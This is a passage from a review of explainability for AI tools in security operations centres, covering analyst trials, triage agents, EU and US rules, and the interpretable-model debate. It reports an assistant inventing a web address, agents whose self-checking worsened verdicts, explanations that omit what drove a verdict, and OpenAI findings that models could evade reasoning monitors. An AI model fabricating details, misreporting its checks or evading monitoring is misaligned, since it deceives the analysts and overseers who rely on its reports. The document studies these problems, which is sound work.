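*It is Not Yet Another Tool* compares the assistant's drafts with the reports analysts filed for 108 tickets. Analysts reused text from most of the drafts, but they often accepted the evidence and made the judgement themselves. They agreed with the verdict in only 67% of cases and kept the recommendation in 69%.

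Many of the disagreements arose because the assistant lacked local information. It labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were caused by a type of connection that makes a private device reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at this university often set up such connections, but none of the assistant's tools contained that fact.

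Analysts also deleted statements of uncertainty from the assistant's drafts of 26 reports. They may have known enough to justify this, but someone who reads the ticket later won't learn that the draft expressed uncertainty.

The researchers found one clearly wrong verdict among the seven cases where the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The alert linked to known malware as background reading, and the assistant treated that malware as if it had been found on the machine. In another draft, the assistant named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so other invented details may have gone unnoticed.

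### Three kinds of text

A language model can write three kinds of explanation in a SOC, and each needs a different check.

A language model can translate another model's feature attributions into sentences. *XG-NID* (Farrukh, Wali and colleagues, 2024) does this for a neural network that detects intrusions, and *HiFi-XAI* uses a language model trained specially for the task. Any errors in the attributions carry over into the sentences, and the translation can add new ones. A maintainer can check the translation against the original numbers.

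If the language model receives an alert without the detector's reasons, its explanation is a guess. In an example from *eX-NIDS* (2025), Llama 3 explained a flagged network connection by calling port 54611 unusual, although computers routinely pick such port numbers for outgoing connections. An explanation can also quote a suspicious message accurately but give a wrong impression of the detector's assessment, a problem that *Grounded but Misleading* (2026) examines.

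A language model can also summarise evidence and link each statement to a record. An analyst can check the summary by opening the records, but may not notice what it leaves out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study of 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced errors.

Finally, the model can describe its own reasoning, either before the answer, as reasoning text, or afterwards. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a detector that first labels network traffic as normal or critical and then writes an explanation in a second pass. The explanation can't have contributed to the label, so it is post-hoc even though the same model wrote it. An analyst can't check a model's account of its own reasoning by opening a log.

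### Comparing styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, published in January 2026, tested whether written reasons work better than other displays. Its author, Mona Rajhans, is a manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives, with four alerts for each style of explanation.

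One style of explanation showed the AI's confidence as a bar. In another, a GPT model wrote two or three sentences that went from an observation to a conclusion. A typical counterfactual explanation was that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The hybrid style showed the confidence bar first and the written reasons on request.

| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
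|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Written reasons were the fastest to use, and the hybrid led to the most correct decisions. But each style was used for only 96 decisions, and the hybrid led to only about four more correct decisions than counterfactuals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

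The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that any of the four styles is better than a verdict alone. The paper doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong or what participants did in those cases. It warns that novices relied too much on written reasons, but gives no separate results for students and analysts. The trust column, which the paper calls "trust calibration", measures how much people trusted the AI, not whether that trust was justified.

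The reported statistical certainty is also surprisingly high. With four alerts per style, a participant could only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Chance alone would typically make such scores vary by about 20 percentage points, but the paper's test result implies that they varied by about 9. That is possible if nearly everyone found the same alerts easy or hard. Otherwise, the differences between styles are less certain than the paper suggests. Rajhans also calls for caution because the sample is small.

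### Giving the model the protocol's rules

A language model can also misread the evidence because it lacks technical knowledge. This is a particular problem with industrial equipment, whose messages contain codes that make sense only to someone who knows the protocol (the rules for how devices communicate). *PAIEL*, by Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, describes a system built at Panasonic that adds these rules to the model's prompt.

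PAIEL takes a single network packet, reads the code for the requested operation, and looks up its official description in a database. It also searches the protocol's documentation for related passages and condenses them. The language model then receives the packet and this material and writes an explanation.

One packet from a building-control system contained the entry "Record Data: 12". The model wrongly explained that the data was 12 bytes long when it lacked the added material, but correctly explained that 12 was the content to be written to a file when it had that material.

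On average, however, the added material made little difference to accuracy. One of the researchers, a network expert, rated explanations of traffic from a real building 4.86 out of 5 for accuracy without the added material and 4.84 with the full system. Relevance ratings rose from 3.18 to 3.82.

The paper also reports a "faithfulness" of 0.876, compared with 0.844 when the model received only passages from the documentation. The score is the share of statements that the supplied material supports, as judged by another language model. It does not measure whether the explanation reflects how the model that wrote it reached its decision.

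Seven SOC analysts who specialised in industrial systems then compared explanations from PAIEL with those from the plain model. They were more willing to use PAIEL's text (4.29 against 2.57 out of 5) and thought it saved more time (4.43 against 3.86), although nobody timed them. They rated PAIEL slightly lower for readability (3.29 against 3.71) and for help in telling normal from abnormal traffic (3.29 against 3.43). The last result matters most for triage, because an analyst who understands that a command writes to a file still has to find out whether anyone authorised it.

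### Whether the text improves decisions

Microsoft's trial of its own phishing agent tested what analysts do when a plausible explanation is wrong. The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so the researchers planted mistakes. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, each analyst's queue contained one malicious email shown with a "harmless" verdict from the agent and one harmless email shown with a "malicious" verdict.

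For the false "harmless" verdicts, the researchers reused reasons that the agent had written for similar emails that really were harmless. For example, they gave an email impersonating Microsoft 365 the explanation for a real Microsoft 365 email. They made sure that no detail in the explanation obviously contradicted the email.

| Analyst's mistake | Control group, no AI | Group that saw verdicts and reasons |
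|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the agent called harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Flagged a harmless email that the agent called malicious | 48% | 54% |

The wrong "harmless" verdicts therefore made analysts much more likely to miss an attack, but the written reasons may not have been the main cause. Analysts saw the verdict on the main screen but had to open a separate file to read the reason, and the researchers had told them that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct.

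The paper concludes that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny, because the difference in the second row was not statistically significant. But the groups were small, and by a rough calculation the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point decrease in this mistake to a 25-point increase.

The agent did save a lot of time. Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no mistakes and closed the emails it considered harmless. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from removing emails from the queue, and only 17% from showing analysts the verdicts and reasons. If the agent missed one in five malicious emails, analysts and agent together would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts working alone, but the difference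 was not statistically significant.

Independent evidence is scarce. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports that 13 non-experts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster with an assistant. But that assistant uses earlier investigations to learn which facts an analyst should look at, and it doesn't write reasons. Mohsin and colleagues report that their own assistant cut investigation time from three hours to one in a simulated exercise, which is weak evidence about a working SOC.

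*Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study as showing that security professionals failed to benefit from generative AI, but that study is about beginners solving exercises. No independent trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the accuracy of working analysts with and without a language model's written reasons.

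SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) mostly wanted people to verify a language model's output before it takes effect. One described experienced colleagues checking it by hand. An assistant is worth having only if checking its report takes less time than doing the investigation.

### Agents that close alerts alone

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common types of language-model agent with nobody checking their work. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through a SIEM and gave the agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 caused by an attack. Each agent started with one alert, searched for evidence, and decided whether to dismiss or escalate the alert. The best type missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

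The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches for an attack alert found no records, four of the five agent types dismissed the alert at least 88% of the time. But an empty result may only mean the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. An analyst who reads "no related activity found" needs to know what the agent searched for.

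Agents made more mistakes when asked to check their own work. One type reviewed and revised its verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes but turning 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Another wrote itself checking questions, and it corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 132. Tsegai and colleagues found that the agents often reinterpreted the evidence they already had instead of looking for more. A model's written statement that it has double-checked a verdict is therefore no reason to trust that verdict.

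The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work between several agents. One proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

This is a large improvement, but two detection rules for web-server errors had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, which made the test easier. Simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.989 compared with AIDA's 0.958. Nobody would have known to do this in advance, and it would work badly wherever ordinary visitors cause such errors. Still, the sample contained only five attack alerts of other kinds, so it is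 a poor test of how well AIDA handles anything but website scans.

Results also differ greatly between tests. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that another agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real attacks and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms. That agent had a different design and was tested on different alerts, so a SOC cannot predict from either result how many attacks an agent would miss among the SOC's own alerts.

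### Whether the written reasons are faithful

Even when a verdict is right, the model may have reached it for reasons that aren't in its written explanation. Researchers can test this by changing something that affects the verdict and checking whether the explanation includes it.

Suppose a researcher records a model's verdicts on 200 alerts, then adds the sentence "A senior analyst thinks this is harmless" to each alert and runs the model again. If 60 verdicts change to "harmless" and only 15 of those 60 explanations mention the senior analyst, the other 45 explanations leave out something that probably decided the verdict. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researcher also has to rerun the original alerts to see how many verdicts change without the added sentence.

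Such a test can reveal an unfaithful explanation but can't prove that the explanations that pass are faithful. One of these might mention the senior analyst but leave out another influence that the researcher didn't think of.

A related test is whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answer when the question changes, as it should if it reflects how the model reaches its answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with 28 participants and GPT-4, an older model. The explanations raised participants' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The questions were not about security. If the result carries over, though, an analyst who has read an assistant's reasons will feel more confident about predicting its mistakes but won't be much better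 at it.

Studies of security explanations often don't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) used a language model to compare explanations with descriptions of the real attacks, and found their quality fairly good. This comparison measures whether an explanation is true of the attack. It covers only activity that the models had correctly identified as an attack, so it leaves out false alarms, where a convincing explanation could mislead an analyst.

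The industrial detector's explanations are easier to test because they can include a small change to the input that should reverse the label. A maintainer can make that change and run the detector again, and if the label stays the same, the explanation was wrong.

Reasoning text may become less informative as models improve. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its new model's reasoning text was substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the text what the model is doing. The decrease appeared at most output lengths, according to the accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

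OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade monitoring of their reasoning text, mostly in tests where they were instructed to. It found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6. A model can thus behave better while its reasoning becomes harder to check. These are OpenAI's own results, and they concern monitoring in general, not alert triage.

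The design of future models could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. A SOC that relies on reasoning text would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

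### One alert, explained twice

Suppose an assistant investigates the payroll clerk's laptop and recommends closing the alert. It could explain this recommendation as follows:

> The download is consistent with routine payroll work and came from a trusted business partner. A thorough review found no signs of malicious activity. The alert can be closed with high confidence.

An analyst could read this in ten seconds but couldn't check any of it without repeating the investigation. The same assistant could instead support the same recommendation with records:

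| Finding | Record |
|---|---|
| The word processor started a command-line tool at 18:42 | Laptop log, entry 88217 |
| The tool downloaded a file from files.example.net | Network log, entry 40576 |
| The address belongs to a payroll supplier added last week | Purchasing database, supplier 2291 |
| No malicious activity in the hour after the download | Laptop log, 18:43 to 19:43: no entries of any kind |

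The last row shows that the assistant treated a missing log as a clean one. A laptop in use produces log entries all the time, so an hour without any suggests that it was switched off, had lost its connection or was no longer recording. The analyst should therefore keep the ticket open. The fluent version contains the same mistake, but the wording "no signs of malicious activity" hides it.

A model can invent an entry number as easily as a web address, so the program that runs the searches should insert the links, as the university's program captured the screenshots itself.

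The table still doesn't show why the model recommended closing the alert. It may have relied on the supplier record, or on a low severity label that isn't in the table. The maintainer can test this by removing the supplier record and running the assistant several more times. If it still recommends closing the alert, the record probably wasn't the deciding factor.

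## What the EU AI Act and other rules require of security tools

None of the main EU and US rules on AI requires a maintainer to test an assistant by rerunning it without the supplier record, and none requires a SOC to use an interpretable model. Where the rules apply, they mostly call for records, output that people can use, and human oversight. Many security tools fall outside the strictest rules.

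The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most detailed of these rules. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, and it divides these duties between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. When a SOC uses a commercial detector, the vendor is the provider and the SOC's organisation is the deployer. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its purpose, such as recruitment, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

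This classification does not depend on the type of model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It added a list of technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, with codes for expert systems, machine learning, generative AI and agentic AI. The list strongly suggests that the Act does not limit high-risk uses to readable models.

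### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 12 prescribes minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. A traffic blocker's log could therefore probably comply by showing what it blocked and when, without giving reasons. A SOC that wants to review an agent's choices later has reason to ask the vendor for fuller records.

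*Article 13*, on the European Commission's website, is the provision closest to explainability. It requires enough transparency for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement covers the output and does not specify whether anyone must be able to follow the calculation. An analyst can interpret a score of 0.93, even from a neural network, if the vendor states that 9% of alerts with that score turned out to be attacks.

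Article 13 also requires instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. A malware detector like Drebin will miss more malware as apps change, so its instructions should include a warning about this. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output. A vendor whose product has no explanation feature could argue that this item doesn't apply, but the product would still have to produce output that the SOC can interpret.

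The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the requirements for human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness is a modest goal. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts became much more likely to miss a malicious email when the agent wrongly labelled it harmless. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require vendors to measure this effect, but its first paragraph does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably want evidence of that. A fast agent may also act before anyone can press a stop button, although the Act requires oversight to match the system's autonomy and risks.

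These three articles help the people who operate a system, while the European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right for people affected by a decision. They can demand an explanation if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover systems listed under critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it further.

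### When the duties start

The high-risk duties, including Articles 12 to 14, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. It still applies from 2 August 2026, the date given in the Sozialministerium's pre-Omnibus consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 or later, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before then.

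Older tools may be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether routine retraining of a detector counts as a significant change.

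### A traffic blocker and an insider-threat score

Suppose a vendor sells two tools built on the same kind of boosted trees. One scores network connections and blocks the suspicious ones. The other scores employees by how likely they are to steal data. On the most natural reading of the Act, their duties differ as follows:

| Tool and purpose | High-risk? | Articles 12–14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
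| Blocks traffic at an ordinary company | No | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Blocks traffic at a waterworks, solely for cybersecurity | Probably not | Probably do not apply | Does not apply |
| Blocks traffic at a waterworks and also controls water pressure for safety | Probably | Probably apply from December 2027 | Does not apply |
| Scores employees as insider threats | Very probably | Very probably apply from December 2027 | Applies if a significant decision rests on the score |

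The blocker at the payroll clerk's company serves none of the purposes in Annex III, so the company can use an opaque model, and the Act doesn't require the tool to keep logs. Providers and deployers of any AI system must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

The waterworks is a harder case. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, AI systems are high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. But recital 55 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, states that components intended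 solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the same distinction.

This exclusion is legally uncertain because a recital explains a law but cannot override its articles, and draft guidelines don't bind a court. The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component. It now includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property, with no exception for cybersecurity. Read literally, this could include the blocker, despite recital 55, because it might misclassify commands to a chlorine pump as an attack and cut them off. A vendor that relies on the recital takes some legal risk with any tool that can interrupt such commands.

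If the same product also monitors water pressure and closes valves to prevent an accident, its purpose is no longer "solely" cybersecurity. Recital 55 lists water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

The relevant part of Annex III for the insider-threat score is the list of employment uses, which, in the copy published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The cybersecurity exclusion doesn't apply, because it concerns only safety components. A vendor's argument that the tool protects data and doesn't manage staff would seem weak, since the tool protects data by evaluating how employees behave.

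The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or behaviour, as an insider-threat score does. A tool that scores devices or accounts is harder to classify. A high score may mean that an outsider has stolen a password, but if only one person uses the account, the score also describes that person's behaviour.

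Suppose the tool ranks an accountant first among 800 employees in the week she resigns. A security manager checks the file server, finds she has copied 3,000 client files, and suspends her access while the company considers dismissing her. If she asks for an explanation under Article 86, the company has to describe the ranking's role and the main elements of the decision, such as the copied files. She would learn little about either from a list of SHAP values. But if the manager had suspended her because of the ranking alone, the reasons for the ranking would arguably be a main element of the decision, and the company would need to find them.

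### Automated decisions under data-protection law

The accountant may have another right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies and has no high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) explains that people can obtain meaningful information about solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, including decisions about their employment. An automatic suspension that stopped the accountant from working might qualify, but blocking a web address for an hour is unlikely to.

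AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The accountant would rely mainly on the GDPR if the tool suspended her on its own, and on Article 86 if the manager made the decision using the score.

A manager's signature alone doesn't determine which right applies. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The case involved two separate companies, so the ruling may not apply to an employer's own tool. Still, it suggests that a SOC should be cautious about calling a decision human if its analysts approve nearly everything the system recommends.

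The same court decided in February 2025 what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was in fact good. Under the ruling, as summarised in the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

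The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a SOC can give one for an opaque model too. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, so a SOC could give the accountant all the weights of a linear model and still fail to explain its decision. The ruling fits earlier guidelines from data-protection authorities, which didn't necessarily require disclosure of the full algorithm, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes.

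However, the phrase "actually applied" implies that the explanation must be faithful, which is a problem for post-hoc methods. LIME, for example, can list different top features each time it explains the same input, so a company would struggle to defend any one list as the procedure it applied. The GDPR doesn't require an interpretable model, but using one makes it easier to explain decisions accurately.

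Counterfactuals also create a security problem. If the company tells the accountant that the tool would have ignored fewer than 500 copied files, a data thief who learns this could avoid detection by copying fewer. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the ruling requires it to give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An employer would have to show that its detection thresholds are trade secrets, or find another legal ground for withholding them.

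### American guidance

US practice relies more on voluntary guidance. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at NIST propose that a system should explain its output with evidence or reasons, that its users should be able to understand the explanation, and that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

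NIST's four principles of explainable AI are voluntary and allow both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. The third is faithfulness, which Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act do not mention. The fourth, that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, would have helped with the Android detectors that kept classifying apps written years after their training data ended.

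More recent guidance deals directly with cyber defence or industrial equipment. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, covers using AI for defence, protecting AI systems and defending against AI-enabled attacks. That month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, for organisations that run equipment such as pumps and power grids.

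The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One, traceability, requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A neural network could meet this standard if its developers documented its training data and tests, even if nobody could explain a particular alert.

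| Text | Does it bind a SOC? | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | No | Understandable and faithful explanations, and a system that recognises its limits |
| NIST's draft profile | No | Security outcomes, with the choice of technology left to the organisation |
| CISA's principles for industrial equipment | No | Human oversight, testing and a safe way to fail |
| Defense Department's traceability principle | As policy within the department, and for vendors only through contracts | Documentation, auditable methods and trained staff |

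## Whether explainability should limit the choice of method

European and American rules leave most SOCs free to use an opaque detector, so each SOC has to decide whether to use one. Specialists already disagreed about this before language models reached SOCs. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) records a workshop at which researchers and security executives argued about how much explanation to demand.

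### A disagreement in 2019

The moderators asked what the security community most wanted from machine-learning researchers. Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech wanted explainable models, including explainable neural networks. He argued that without an explanation, nobody can reason about a model's accuracy or robustness.

Lee's claim is too strong when applied to accuracy, because a SOC can measure accuracy without knowing how a model works, as long as the test resembles real use. The claim is more convincing for robustness, because attackers look for inputs that the testers didn't think of. Anyone who can read Drebin's weights can see in advance which harmless-looking additions would lower an app's score.

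Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain thought people were overemphasising explainability. He said developers use machine learning for problems that nobody has been able to solve with handwritten programs or logic that people can understand. He also doubted that simpler methods are readable in practice, since a working system built from decision trees would contain thousands of trees with thousands of leaves. Lee replied that a tree produces rules an expert can read and compare with what they know about the field, whereas an analyst can't tell which units of a neural network will respond to an input.

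Lee is right about a single short tree, and Papernot is right about a large collection of trees. They therefore disagree partly about whether a model small enough to read can work well enough, which can be tested one task at a time.

Papernot added that people often give intuitive but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. The study of 12 analysts supports him to some extent, since most of their correct verdicts lacked an acceptable explanation. But people in a SOC can ask a colleague follow-up questions. One analyst's bad reasoning affects the tickets that analyst handles, whereas a detector can repeat the same mistake on every similar event.

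Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike agreed with Lee that explainability was an important request, but suggested that one model could detect an attack and another explain what had happened. He doubted that explanations of a model's lowest levels would help operators much. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University considered explanations important wherever people and machines work together, but thought Papernot might be right about security, and that debugging tools might matter more. Sandia's later trial fits this view, because its analysts rarely opened the explanations while its model maintainers wanted more of them.

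Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs treated explainability as part of model assurance, or good grounds for confidence in a model. He also wanted controls on the whole deployment to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a cap on the number of machines a system can isolate in an hour works equally well for readable and opaque models. According to the National Academies' *Wrap-Up Discussion*, he suggested that vendors publish something like a bill of materials, so that buyers could verify what machine learning contributes to a product.

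Papernot and Venables complained that people use "explainability" to mean different things. At the workshop, for example, Lee wanted to know how a model would behave under attack, while Krasser wanted to tell an operator what had happened. A log of the attacker's steps would be enough for Krasser's purpose, but it would not answer Lee's question.

### What the government's workshop asked for

Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020) reproduces the two reports from a June 2019 workshop on AI and cybersecurity held by US government research bodies. Both call for research on making AI explainable and accountable, and the longer one points out that unexplained output makes a faulty system harder to debug. Neither directly addresses whether a SOC should reject a method that nobody can explain.

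One proposal is to estimate how much each training example influenced a decision. This would mainly help a maintainer, who could find and remove a mislabelled file, and would be of little use to an analyst trying to close a ticket.

The reports support several sides of the argument. The longer one notes that machines can learn attack patterns that people often can't describe, which supports Papernot's position. It also favours defences that produce evidence for their decisions. Both reports call for human-readable rules that approximate a system's behaviour, to help people judge how far to trust it. Such rules would be a post-hoc explanation of an opaque system, and could be unfaithful wherever the approximation was poor.

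The longer report also proposes research on analysing a decision's consequences to determine where people should be involved. AI often locks down suspicious activity until a person can review it, which the participants thought acceptable while such systems remained limited in scope. In an electricity grid, the same precaution could be too disruptive or dangerous.

### Using only readable models when the stakes are high

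Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She rejects the common belief that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. To illustrate this belief, she reproduces a graph from a DARPA research programme that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The graph has no units and is not based on data.

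Rudin finds that the difference in performance between algorithms is often insignificant when the data consist of meaningful features. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

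Her second argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the original model in every case, it could replace that model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

Even an explanation that predicts the output correctly may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

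A readable model also makes it easier to account for facts the model doesn't have. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to adjust its score without knowing by how much. SOC analysts constantly have the same problem. In the earlier Drebin example, an analyst who learns that the unfamiliar address belongs to the torch app's developer can subtract the address's points and see that Drebin would still flag the app. With an opaque score of 0.93, the analyst can't tell how much the address contributed, although the SOC may be able to run the detector again with the address changed.

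Another argument for this position is based on the Rashomon property, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Suppose the best possible detector catches 90% of attacks and a SOC would accept anything above 89%. Thousands of detectors might qualify, each using the features differently. A larger and more varied group is more likely to include a detector that a person can understand. COMPAS seems to be such a case, since Rudin reports that three short rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does.

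This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Many neural networks could have nearly the same accuracy without any short rule list matching them. Detectors that score equally well in a test may also perform differently once attackers change their methods. But if the search finds a readable model that performs as well as an opaque one, the SOC has little reason to prefer the opaque one.

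Rudin has never come across a high-stakes application that required an opaque model, but she accepts that one could exist. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise opposes opaque models for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and says that most people never attempt a readable alternative. By this standard, a vendor selling an opaque detector to a SOC would have to show that it had seriously tried to build a readable one, and how much worse that one was.

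Rudin's experience comes from health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the features often mean something to people, unlike the bytes of a program or the packets of a network connection. In the Android comparisons, the loss of accuracy ranged from nothing to missing a large share of the malware, depending on the features and the period.

It is also hard to say which security decisions are high-stakes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* describes high-stakes decisions as those in which a single false positive or false negative could be too many. A SOC that tolerates 100 false alarms a day evidently doesn't treat each one as a disaster, but one missed ransomware attack could stop a hospital from working. The same detector makes both errors, and when an alert is dismissed, nobody knows yet whether it was a false alarm or a real attack.

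In security, attackers also want to read the model. The government workshop's reports warn that attackers can query an AI system to learn its decision logic. A SOC can show the weights to its analysts and keep them from outsiders, but a vendor that sells the same readable detector to thousands of customers can't be sure that no customer is an attacker. Still, opacity offers limited protection, because attackers can query an opaque detector too.

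### Choosing by tested performance

The opposing argument comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) considers the demand that a system, or the expert relying on it, should justify the system's recommendations. This would require a model of causes and effects in the field, and principles for acting on them.

London replies that medical knowledge of causes is often too incomplete for this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because they could see that it worked. He argues that when knowledge of causes is so uncertain, verifying that a method produces good results can be more important than explaining how it does so.

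London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make diagnoses and predictions, and underestimate actuarial methods, which calculate a prediction from statistics. A SOC that rejects a better detector because nobody can explain it may end up relying on human judgements that are worse and also unexplained. But this is a weak argument for opaque models in particular, because an actuarial method can be a short formula that anyone can read.

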